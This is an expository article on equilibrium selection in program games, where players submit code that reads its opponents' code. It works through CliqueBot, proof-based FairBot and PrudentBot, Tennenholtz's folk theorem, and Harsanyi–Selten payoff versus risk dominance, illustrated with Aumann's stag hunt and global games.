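# Risk dominance, payoff dominance and Harsanyi–Selten equilibrium selection in program games

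## What program games are and why they have many equilibria

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the others' code and outputs a move, which is then played in an ordinary game called the base game. Economists and computer scientists have studied program games since the 1980s, mainly because mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the program game even when it is not an equilibrium of the base game. But a program game typically has a great many equilibria, some cooperative and some not, and the standard solution concept, Nash equilibrium, does not select among them.

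Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that deals with this problem. The best-known theory, published by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1988, weighs two criteria against each other. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that gives every player more, while risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. The two criteria can favour different equilibria, and whether they do in a program game depends on the programs and their payoffs.

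### The base game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual base game. Two players each cooperate or defect, and each cell below lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 3 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 2 for mutual cooperation, P = 0 for mutual defection and S = −1 for cooperating against a defector. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers.

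The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the argument for defection for any payoffs in this order. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for player 2.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response. Players may also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over moves. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 3q − p, which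 is largest at p = 0 whatever q is. The same holds for player 2, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the base game, even when mixed strategies are allowed. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off, because both players would gain 2.

### Submitting programs instead of moves

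X(Y) is the move that program X outputs after reading program Y. If player 1 submits X and player 2 submits Y, player 1 plays X(Y), player 2 plays Y(X), and they receive the payoffs the matrix assigns to those moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that neither player can earn more by changing only their own program. The term comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*.

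A program that runs forever outputs no move, so the definition needs a rule about halting. Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops, in which every program stops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows a program that never halts to be treated as if it had defected. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines payoffs only when the programs halt against each other with probability 1, and compares only programs that do. These conventions matter little for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

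The players in a program game are the people or systems that submit the programs. Tennenholtz describes them as programmers whose code runs on a shared computer. Cooper and colleagues list other interpretations, including principals who design AI agents, parties to smart contracts, people who write prompts for language models, and institutions with transparent rules. In every case, the players choose their programs without seeing each other's choices. The code becomes visible only afterwards, when the programs can respond to it but the players can't.

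The selection problem exists because players submit their programs simultaneously. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld described the alternative, in which one player goes first and submits a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its move. The second player sees this and does best to submit a program that cooperates. When players submit simultaneously, each must guess which program the other will submit, and a cooperative program is only worth submitting if it is compatible with the other player's.

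### Programs that cooperate with their copies

The simplest programs ignore their input. DefectBot always defects and CooperateBot always cooperates. If both players submit DefectBot, each earns 0. A player who switches to another program still faces defection and so earns 0 or −1. The pair (DefectBot, DefectBot) is therefore a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that replacing each move in a base-game equilibrium where nobody randomizes with the program that always plays it gives an equilibrium of the program game. Access to source code preserves mutual defection as an equilibrium and adds others.

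CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's program text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. A player who switches to any other program, even one that differs by a single character, faces defection and earns at most 0. So (CliqueBot, CliqueBot) is also an equilibrium. If one player submits CliqueBot and the other submits DefectBot, both programs defect, but this is not an equilibrium because the player who submitted DefectBot could earn 2 instead of 0 by switching to CliqueBot.

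Several people found this program independently. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, Howard in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), Ariel Rubinstein in 1998, and Tennenholtz in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies. They regard this as its main defect. If two programmers write CliqueBot slightly differently, their programs will defect against each other. One remedy is to recognize similar programs as well as exact copies, as the economist Mikio Nakayama's generalization of Howard's program does. Another is to work out what the opponent's program will do instead of comparing texts.

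DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", takes this second route. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it does not. Barasz and colleagues call it FairBot and credit the idea to Vladimir Slepnev. When DUPOC plays against its copy, both programs find a proof and cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, and is surprising because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which looks like an infinite regress.

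Löb's theorem concerns formal systems strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, such as the standard axioms known as Peano arithmetic. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it also proves P itself. When a system proves only true statements, "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every P, even a false one, but the system cannot prove this for every P. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway.

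Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two DUPOCs as follows.

1. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the code alone it follows that if B is provable then A is true, and that if A is provable then B is true.
2. Suppose "A and B" were provable. Then A would be provable and B would be provable, so by step 1 both would be true. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, and hence it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
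3. That is precisely the condition in Löb's theorem. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each program finds its proof, and both cooperate.

DUPOC cannot be implemented as stated, because no procedure can decide in general whether a proof exists. A working version searches all proofs up to some length and then stops. Duclaux and colleagues study this version and confirm that two copies cooperate once the length limit is large enough. They have checked the argument with Lean, a system for verifying proofs by computer.

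The theorem applies to whatever statement the programs try to prove, not just to cooperation. Oesterheld illustrates this in the interview with Filan by relabelling the moves A and B. Two programs that output A on finding a proof that the other outputs A will both output A, whichever move that is. CupodBot, a mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, and two copies of it defect. Cooperation between DUPOCs thus depends on which outcome the programmer chose to make self-fulfilling.

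Against CooperateBot, DUPOC finds a proof of cooperation, cooperates, and earns 2, when defecting would have earned 3. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The second proof has to use a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A program such as DUPOC or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and Peano arithmetic alone cannot establish that no such proof exists. With the stronger system, PrudentBot can verify that its copy passes the second test. The first test then involves the same circular argument that Löb's theorem resolved for DUPOC.

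CliqueBot, DUPOC and PrudentBot never cooperate when their opponent defects, a property that Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable. For the proof-based programs, this assumes that the formal system proves only true statements. Against an unexploitable program, a player can earn 2 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection or −1 from cooperating alone, but never 3 from defecting alone. Any unexploitable program that cooperates with its copy is therefore a best response to that copy, so the two form an equilibrium.

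The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld introduced in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), reaches cooperation by simulation and needs no logic. With a small probability ε it cooperates without looking at the opponent, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. Without the random chance of stopping, two copies would run each other forever. With it, each program in the chain runs the next with probability 1 − ε, so the chain ends with probability 1, after (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or nine when ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats the opponent's previous move.

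The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The cooperative equilibrium therefore exists only if ε is not too large, and Oesterheld gives 2/3 as the limit. To see why, suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability p each time it runs. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the opponent's expected payoff is 3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p. This increases with p when ε is below 2/3, so the opponent's best response is full cooperation, which yields 2. Switching to DefectBot yields 0.3 at ε = 0.1 but 2.4 at ε = 0.8, where the cooperative equilibrium no longer exists.

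The programs differ mainly in how well they do against opponents that ignore code. The payoffs below follow from the matrix and rules just described.

| Program submitted | Payoff against its copy | Payoff against CooperateBot | Payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
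| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 2 | −ε |

No program in the table earns more against a copy of itself than CooperateBot does, but (CooperateBot, CooperateBot) is not an equilibrium because either player can raise their payoff to 3 by switching to DefectBot.

### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are only two of the outcomes that program equilibria can sustain. Tennenholtz's main result is that a combination of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it with some choice of (possibly mixed) strategies and it gives every player at least what he calls their threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible.

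The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. To sustain a chosen outcome, all players submit the same program, which contains each player's strategy for that outcome and a strategy for punishing each possible deviator. The program compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it plays its own player's part in the chosen outcome. If one player's text differs, it plays the punishment for that player. A deviator then gets no more than the threat point, so deviating brings no gain. Game theorists call similar results for repeated games "folk theorems". In those games, the prospect of later punishment deters players from deviating. A program game needs only one round because the punishment is already in the code.

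In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the harshest punishment is defection and the best reply to it earns 0, so the threat point is 0 for both players. No equilibrium can give a player less, since DefectBot earns at least 0 against every program. Any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least 0 is attainable in equilibrium. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, they expect 3q − p and 3p − q. Both payoffs are at least 0 exactly when neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives an example in which one player cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the other always does. Here the first player would expect 2.4 and the second 0.8. The second player would prefer a better bargain, but the first player's program defects against any other submission, so deviating would earn the second player at most 0.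 An outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects cannot be an equilibrium, because the cooperator would get −1.

The program game has a continuum of equilibrium outcomes, whereas the base game has one. Many of these outcomes split the gains unequally, so the players face a bargaining problem as well as the problem of reaching cooperation.

The wide range of equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem depends on programs being able to compare their texts, and restricting the programs can shrink that range. Cooper and colleagues show that programs which work only by simulating each other cannot attain all of these equilibria unless they share a source of random numbers. Such programs can still achieve mutual cooperation in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, as the ε-grounded FairBot does.

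### Selecting an outcome and selecting a program

In a program game, asking which equilibrium the players will reach can mean asking which outcome they will reach, such as mutual cooperation or mutual defection, or which programs they will use to get there. These questions are the same in the base game, where the players' moves are the outcome. In the program game, a single outcome usually has many equilibria that produce it.

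An enumeration by Duclaux and colleagues illustrates the distinction. They restrict both players to a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and compute every equilibrium, including mixtures over programs. They find 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points of the equilibrium set, and these fall into three connected groups. In one group the players always cooperate and earn 2 each. In another they always defect and earn 0. The third consists of a single equilibrium in which both players randomize over three programs, cooperate with each other with probability 11/18, and have an expected payoff of 3/2. Choosing among the groups selects an outcome, whereas the equilibria within the cooperative group all give the same payoffs and differ only in the mixture of programs. In each of those cooperative equilibria, both players submit DUPOC with probability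 at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them.

A theory that determines the outcome may not determine which programs the players should submit. Suppose both players are convinced they should cooperate, and one submits CliqueBot while the other submits DUPOC. CliqueBot defects because DUPOC's text differs from its own. DUPOC cannot prove a falsehood, so it finds no proof that CliqueBot cooperates, and it defects too. Each player earns 0, the same as if neither had tried to cooperate. Other mismatched pairs still cooperate, so how often the choice of program matters depends on which programs cooperate with one another.

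Players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld worries about programs that people write independently, perhaps years apart, because an extra space is enough to stop two CliqueBots from matching. They also fail to match if one is written as "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", although both mean the same thing.

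Since Tennenholtz, most researchers have tried to replace CliqueBot with something less brittle, and so have taken a position on the second question that has little formal backing so far. A pair of CliqueBots is as good as a pair of DUPOCs by the standard of Nash equilibrium. Researchers prefer DUPOC because it is "robust", but Oesterheld concedes in the interview that robustness here is an intuition and not a solution concept. He recalls a game theorist at a conference who found it strange that robustness was missing from the formal theory.

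## The case for payoff dominance

Payoff dominance is the most direct criterion for choosing which outcome the players should reach. If one equilibrium gives every player more than any other does, everyone wants to reach it, and by this criterion each player should do their part in it. Two players earn 2 each if both submit CliqueBot and 0 each if both submit DefectBot, so payoff dominance favours the CliqueBot equilibrium.

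The idea that players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium seems obvious, but game theorists have struggled to derive it from their standard assumptions about rational players. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in their 1988 theory, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995. Much of the argument concerns a stag hunt devised by Robert Aumann.

### Aumann's stag hunt

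Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch the stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The story comes from Rousseau, and Aumann gave it these payoffs:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hare hunter earns slightly less when the other player also hunts hare. Gold and Colman (2018) suggest in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that this may be because both chase the same animal.

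Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to hare gets 8 instead of 9. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 7. In a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, each hunts stag with probability 7/8 and expects 7.875. This is because if the other player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 9p on average and hunting hare yields 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p, which are equal at p = 7/8. Hunting stag together payoff-dominates the other two equilibria.

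Hunting hare is much safer, because it never yields less than 7, while hunting stag can yield 0, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten discussed the example at length because their two criteria select different equilibria.

### Why best responses do not settle the choice

In standard game theory, a rational player forms a belief about what the others will do and chooses a best response. A hunter should therefore hunt stag only if they are at least 7/8 sure that the other will. To become that sure, they have to predict the other hunter's choice, which depends in turn on how sure the other is of them. Each has a reason to hunt stag if the other does, but neither has a reason that doesn't depend on the other's choice.

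The usual argument for Nash equilibrium does not favour stag over hare. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, theorists since von Neumann and Morgenstern have started by assuming that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists and that the players know it. If the theory recommends one strategy to each player, those strategies must form a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise someone would do better by ignoring the recommendation. This rules out one hunter going for the stag while the other goes for a hare, but it is equally consistent with a theory that always recommends stag and one that always recommends hare.

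The same problem arises in games without the danger of hunting stag alone. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose H or L. They get 2 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and nothing if their choices differ. Nearly everyone who plays this game in experiments chooses H. But H is the best response only if a player thinks the other is likely enough to choose it, so best-response reasoning is circular here too.

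Gold and Colman consider two ways of breaking the circle and reject both. The first is to treat the other player's choices as equally likely, since there is no evidence either way. H then yields 1 on average, compared with 1/2 for L. Gold and Colman object that the other player can reproduce this reasoning and would then choose H for certain, which contradicts the assumption of equal chances. The initial belief therefore cannot last, but revising it only strengthens the case for H. A more serious problem for payoff dominance is that the same assumption favours hare in Aumann's stag hunt, by 7.5 to 4.5.

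The second is salience. Thomas Schelling showed that people are good at coordinating on whatever stands out, and the outcome in which both players choose H does stand out. But noticing this gives a player a reason to choose H only if they expect the other player to act on it. Gold and Colman accept that salience may explain how people coordinate, but they deny that it makes choosing H rational, because the expectation that the other player will act on it still needs to be justified.

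### Harsanyi and Selten's argument

Harsanyi and Selten responded by adding an assumption, the payoff-dominance principle, which states that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten argued that risk matters only when players are uncertain about what the others will do. If one equilibrium is better for everyone, it is obvious what each player should do, so there is no uncertainty for risk dominance to address. An agreement to play that equilibrium would also seem to need no enforcement, since nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it.

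Van Damme describes the assumption behind payoff dominance as collective rationality, meaning that players can count on each other to act on a shared interest. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure therefore gives payoff comparisons priority over risk comparisons and selects the stag equilibrium.

Van Damme does not find the argument fully convincing. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded the principle as a temporary and unsatisfactory solution. The argument's weak point is its claim that the choice is obvious. Hunting stag is the obvious choice for a hunter who expects the other hunter to find it obvious too, but the argument was meant to establish that expectation.

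Another difficulty is that payoff dominance can change when the players' incentives do not. Suppose we subtract 8 from a hunter's payoff whenever the other hunter goes for the stag. Hunting stag together now yields 1 each, hunting hare together still yields 7 each, and if the hunters choose differently, both get 0. Neither hunter can affect the subtraction from their own payoff, so each still gains 1 by matching a stag hunter and 7 by matching a hare hunter. The best response to every belief is therefore the same as before, but payoff dominance now selects hare instead of stag.

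Van Damme notes that Harsanyi and Selten's solution can differ between games with identical best responses, as it does here. Someone who thinks a rational player should consider only the effects of their own choice will see this as a defect. A defender of collective rationality can reply that the two hunters together have different things to gain in the two games.

### Team reasoning

Theories of team reasoning try to justify payoff dominance, which Harsanyi and Selten simply assumed. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the main versions, and Gold and Colman defend the approach. Individual reasoners ask what they want and what they should do to achieve it, given what they expect the others to do, whereas team reasoners ask what the group wants and what they should do to play their part in achieving it.

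In the stag hunt, a team reasoner proceeds as follows.

1. Compare the four combinations of choices from the point of view of the pair.
2. Identify the best combination for the pair, if there is exactly one. Here it is both hunting stag.
3. Choose one's own part in that combination, which is to hunt stag.

Team reasoning avoids the circle because its first two steps don't require either hunter to predict what the other will do. If both hunters know that they both reason this way, each can be confident that the other will hunt stag.

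Team reasoning is different from altruism because it requires players to evaluate combinations of choices, and caring more about each other does not by itself make them do so. Gold and Colman show the difference by supposing that each player maximizes a weighted average of the two players' payoffs. In Hi-Lo, the players always receive the same amount, so averaging leaves every payoff unchanged and there are still two equilibria. In Aumann's stag hunt, equal weights turn both payoffs into 4 when the hunters choose differently, while hunting stag together still yields 9 and hunting hare together 7. A hunter who cares equally about both payoffs and expects the other to hunt hare will therefore still hunt hare. A hunter who cared only about the other's payoff would hunt stag whatever the other did, but no degree of altruism helps in Hi-Lo.

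The theory's main weakness is in explaining why anyone should reason as a member of a team. Gold and Colman argue that choosing the payoff-dominant outcome is rational for players who identify with the group. They see large and probably insuperable problems in showing that identifying with the group is itself rational, and think moral reasons for it are more promising. Bacharach treated group identification as a psychological matter that depends on how a player frames the problem. He also developed a version of the theory for players who are unsure whether the others reason as a team. So team reasoning supports payoff dominance for some players, but a general theory of rational play would need more.

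Applying team reasoning to programs also requires an explanation of why players would reason as a team about their programs but not about their moves. If a team maximizes the sum of its members' payoffs, its members will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, since the total is 4 if both players cooperate, 2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Such players have no need for programs that read each other's code.

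One possible explanation is that a mistake about the other player lowers a player's payoff less in the program game than in the base game. Someone who cooperates against a defector in the base game earns −1, when defecting would have earned 0. Submitting CliqueBot against DefectBot earns 0, the same as submitting DefectBot. A cautious player might therefore reason as a team member when choosing a program but still refuse to cooperate unconditionally.

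### Aumann's objection

Aumann attacked the idea that an agreement to hunt stag would enforce itself. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), he considered hunters who can talk before they choose but cannot make binding commitments. A hunter who intends to hunt stag wants the other to hunt stag too, because this yields 9 instead of 0. A hunter who intends to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag, because this yields 8 instead of 7. Both would promise to hunt stag, so the promise does not reveal what the hunter intends. An agreement to hunt stag therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do" (Aumann, quoted in Charness, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, 1998).

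The objection shows, as van Damme puts it, that talking cannot create trust where there was none. It does not show that hunting hare is rational, because hunters who would have trusted each other without talking can still hunt stag together.

Other economists accept Aumann's logic but doubt that it describes what people would do. A hunter who promises to hunt stag and expects to be believed earns 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting hare, so they have a reason to keep the promise. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call such a message self-committing. It is not self-signaling, which would require the speaker to want to be believed only when the message is true. Aumann holds that a message must be self-signaling to be informative, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that a self-committing promise will often be enough.

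Farrell suggested that the strength of Aumann's criticism depends on whether the hunter decides before or after speaking. Farrell finds the criticism compelling if the hunter has already decided, but thinks the matter is unclear if the hunter speaks first. The order also mattered in Charness's experiments, where a promise to play stag led to high rates of coordination when senders spoke before choosing but had no statistically detectable effect when they had already chosen.

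In a footnote to his 1995 paper on equilibrium selection, Harsanyi reported that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria" (quoted in Charness). He reasoned that players who cannot make enforceable agreements cannot secure the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even if they can talk beforehand.

This is a larger change than Aumann's argument requires. Aumann undermined one reason for expecting players to reach the better equilibrium, which was that they could agree on it. He did not show that players who reason collectively would fail to reach it without an agreement. Harsanyi's new position makes most sense if we also assume that players reason only as individuals, so that an agreement was their best hope of coordinating on the stag.

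### Promises about programs

Harsanyi's reason for abandoning payoff dominance applies to games without enforceable agreements, and programs make some agreements enforceable. Once a player has submitted CliqueBot, the program will cooperate with a copy of itself, and the player cannot change that. But the players still choose their programs without seeing each other's choices, and a promise to submit CliqueBot is no more binding than a promise to hunt stag in a stag hunt.

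A promise to submit CliqueBot is, however, more credible than a promise to hunt stag. Suppose player 1 promises to submit CliqueBot but intends to submit DefectBot. If player 2 believes the promise and submits CliqueBot, both programs defect and player 1 earns 0, the same as if player 2 had submitted DefectBot. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by lying, whereas a hunter who lies about hunting stag gains 1. Aumann's argument depends on that gain, so it does not apply to a choice between CliqueBot and DefectBot.

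The same is true whenever both players are restricted to unexploitable programs, which never cooperate when the opponent defects. Two such programs either both cooperate or both defect, so the players always earn the same amount. A player who has chosen DUPOC wants the other player to choose a program that cooperates with DUPOC, and so does best to announce the choice truthfully. Farrell's distinction between deciding before and after speaking makes no difference here, because a player who has already submitted a program still gains nothing by misleading the other about it.

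Aumann's objection applies again when a program is even slightly exploitable, as the ε-grounded FairBot is. These are the payoffs when the players choose between this program, with ε = 0.1, and DefectBot:

| | Player 2 submits ε-grounded FairBot | Player 2 submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits ε-grounded FairBot** | 2, 2 | −0.1, 0.3 |
| **Player 1 submits DefectBot** | 0.3, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

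The payoffs have the same order as in Aumann's stag hunt. A player who intends to submit DefectBot earns 0.3 if the other player submits the ε-grounded FairBot and 0 otherwise, so they have a reason to falsely promise to submit the ε-grounded FairBot themselves. Making ε smaller reduces the gain from lying, but any gain is enough for Aumann's argument when messages don't directly affect payoffs.

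### What payoff dominance selects

Payoff dominance rules out DefectBot whenever the available programs allow an equilibrium in which a program cooperates with its copy. Two copies of CliqueBot, DUPOC, PrudentBot or the ε-grounded FairBot (with ε below 2/3) earn 2 each, while two DefectBots earn 0 each. Two CooperateBots also earn 2 each, but they are not an equilibrium, and payoff dominance compares only equilibria. If CooperateBot and DefectBot are the only programs available, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so there is no other equilibrium to compare it with.

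The criterion also ranks the three groups of equilibria that Duclaux and colleagues found in their library of eight programs. The cooperative group, with a payoff of 2, comes first, followed by the mixed equilibrium with 3/2 and the group in which everyone defects. If the players can submit any program, the folk theorem implies that there are also efficient equilibria that divide the gains unequally. Mutual cooperation does not payoff-dominate those that give one player more than 2.

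Even when the players agree on mutual cooperation, payoff dominance does not determine which program they should submit. The table below gives the payoff for every pairing of four programs, which is the same for both players in each pairing.

| | CliqueBot | DUPOC | PrudentBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DUPOC** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
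| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with either of the proof-based programs, DUPOC and PrudentBot, but Barasz and colleagues proved that those two cooperate with each other. All five pairings that give each player 2 are equilibria, and none payoff-dominates another. Payoff dominance does rule out some mixed equilibria. In one, both players choose between CliqueBot and DUPOC with equal probability, so they fail to cooperate half the time and expect only 1 each.

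Team reasoning does no better, because its second step requires a single best combination and here there are five. If each player chooses CliqueBot, DUPOC or PrudentBot with equal probability, their programs cooperate in five cases out of nine, and each player's expected payoff is 10/9, or about 1.11.

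## The case for risk dominance

Players who reason only as individuals may have little basis for predicting what the other will do. The case for risk dominance is that such players will choose the equilibrium that is safer under that uncertainty. This requires less of them than payoff dominance does, because neither has to trust the other to act on a shared interest. In a program game, the selection depends on how much a player loses by submitting a conditionally cooperative program when the other has submitted DefectBot. With CliqueBot or DUPOC the loss is zero, so risk dominance favours cooperation. That can change if reading the other program lowers a player's payoff or if the cooperative program is exploitable.

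### Losses from deviating alone

Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance first for games with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria. An equilibrium is strict if each player would earn less by deviating alone, and the amount a player would lose is that player's deviation loss. One equilibrium risk-dominates the other if the product of the two players' deviation losses is larger at that equilibrium than at the other.

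In Aumann's stag hunt, each player's deviation loss is 1 at the stag equilibrium and 7 at the hare equilibrium. The products of the two players' losses are 1 and 49, so the hare equilibrium risk-dominates the stag equilibrium by a wide margin.

In a symmetric game, risk dominance picks the strategy that is the best response to a 50–50 belief about the other player. Suppose both players choose A in one equilibrium and B in the other, and a player who deviates alone loses L at the A equilibrium and M at the B equilibrium. A player who thinks the other will choose A with probability p expects to gain pL − (1 − p)M by choosing A instead of B. This is positive when p is above M/(L + M), which is below 1/2 exactly when L is larger than M. In the stag hunt, the threshold for hunting stag is 7/8, as before. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls an equilibrium p-dominant if each player's strategy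 is a best response whenever they think the others will play their part with probability at least p. Hunting stag is 7/8-dominant and hunting hare is 1/8-dominant.

In an asymmetric game, the two players have different thresholds. Van Damme shows that A has the larger product of losses exactly when the players' thresholds for choosing A add up to less than 1, so a low threshold for one player can offset a high threshold for the other. He also gives a geometric version, which compares the areas of the sets of beliefs that make each equilibrium strategy a best response for both players. In the stag hunt, the set for stag covers 1/64 of all possible pairs of beliefs and the set for hare covers 49/64. In models of evolution and learning, an equilibrium with a larger area is harder to upset.

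Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from four axioms:

1. In every game, either one equilibrium dominates the other or neither does.
2. Neither dominates in a symmetric game in which the players prefer different equilibria.
3. Two games with the same best responses have the same answer.
4. If A dominates or the two are tied, and A then becomes more attractive to one player while all other payoffs stay the same, A dominates.

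The proof relies on the fact that best responses in these games depend only on the two thresholds. If the thresholds add up to 1, the game has the same best responses as a symmetric game of conflicting interests, so axioms 2 and 3 imply a tie. Raising a player's payoff at A lowers that player's threshold for choosing A, and axiom 4 then breaks the tie in A's favour.

Subtracting 8 from the payoffs against a stag hunter showed that payoff dominance violates the third axiom. The subtraction does not change any deviation loss, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant both before and after it.

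### Where the 50–50 belief comes from

A 50–50 belief is a natural starting point for a player who knows nothing about the other, but Gold and Colman object that it cannot last once both players reason from it. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) justified risk dominance differently. They analyzed what they called a global game, in which chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games and each player observes them with a small error. For two players with two strategies each, they proved that as the error vanishes, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies forces the players to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

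Morris and Shin (2000) explain the argument in *Global Games* with an example from the 1993 paper. Two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. If θ is above 1, investing is better whatever the other player does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is better. If θ is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for both to stay out. Each player initially regards every value of θ as equally likely, then sees only a signal equal to θ plus their own random error. A player with signal x who invests therefore expects to earn x minus the probability that the other stays out.

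1. A player whose signal is below 0 stays out, whatever the other does.
2. A player whose signal is exactly 0 thinks the other's signal is as likely to be below 0 as above it. There is at least an even chance that the other stays out, so investing yields at most −1/2. Players with signals slightly above 0 therefore stay out as well.
3. The same reasoning applies at the new, higher cutoff. A player whose signal equals the cutoff k can expect at most k − 1/2 from investing, so the cutoff keeps rising until it reaches 1/2.
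4. A mirror-image argument starts with players whose signals are above 1, who always invest, and lowers their cutoff until it also reaches 1/2.

Players thus invest if their signal is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below. A player loses θ by staying out when the other invests and 1 − θ by investing when the other stays out, so investing is also risk-dominant exactly when θ is above 1/2.

In this argument, a player at the cutoff holds the 50–50 belief because they cannot tell whose signal is higher, and the other player's reasoning doesn't contradict it. But a player with a very accurate signal of 0.7 is almost certain that the other will invest. Morris and Shin therefore treat the 50–50 calculation as a shortcut for finding the outcome and don't claim that it describes how the players reason.

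Van Damme works through a stag hunt of the same kind. Players who hunt stag together get 4 each, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hare hunter gets x if the other also hunts hare and x + 1 otherwise. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium until x reaches 3, but players who observe x with a small error switch to hare at 3/2. When x is between 3/2 and 3, they hunt hare even though both would be better off hunting stag.

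These results require each strategy to have some chance, however small, of being dominant, since otherwise the elimination cannot start. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) extended the argument to any number of players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. A single outcome still survives in these larger games, but which one can depend on fine details of the errors.

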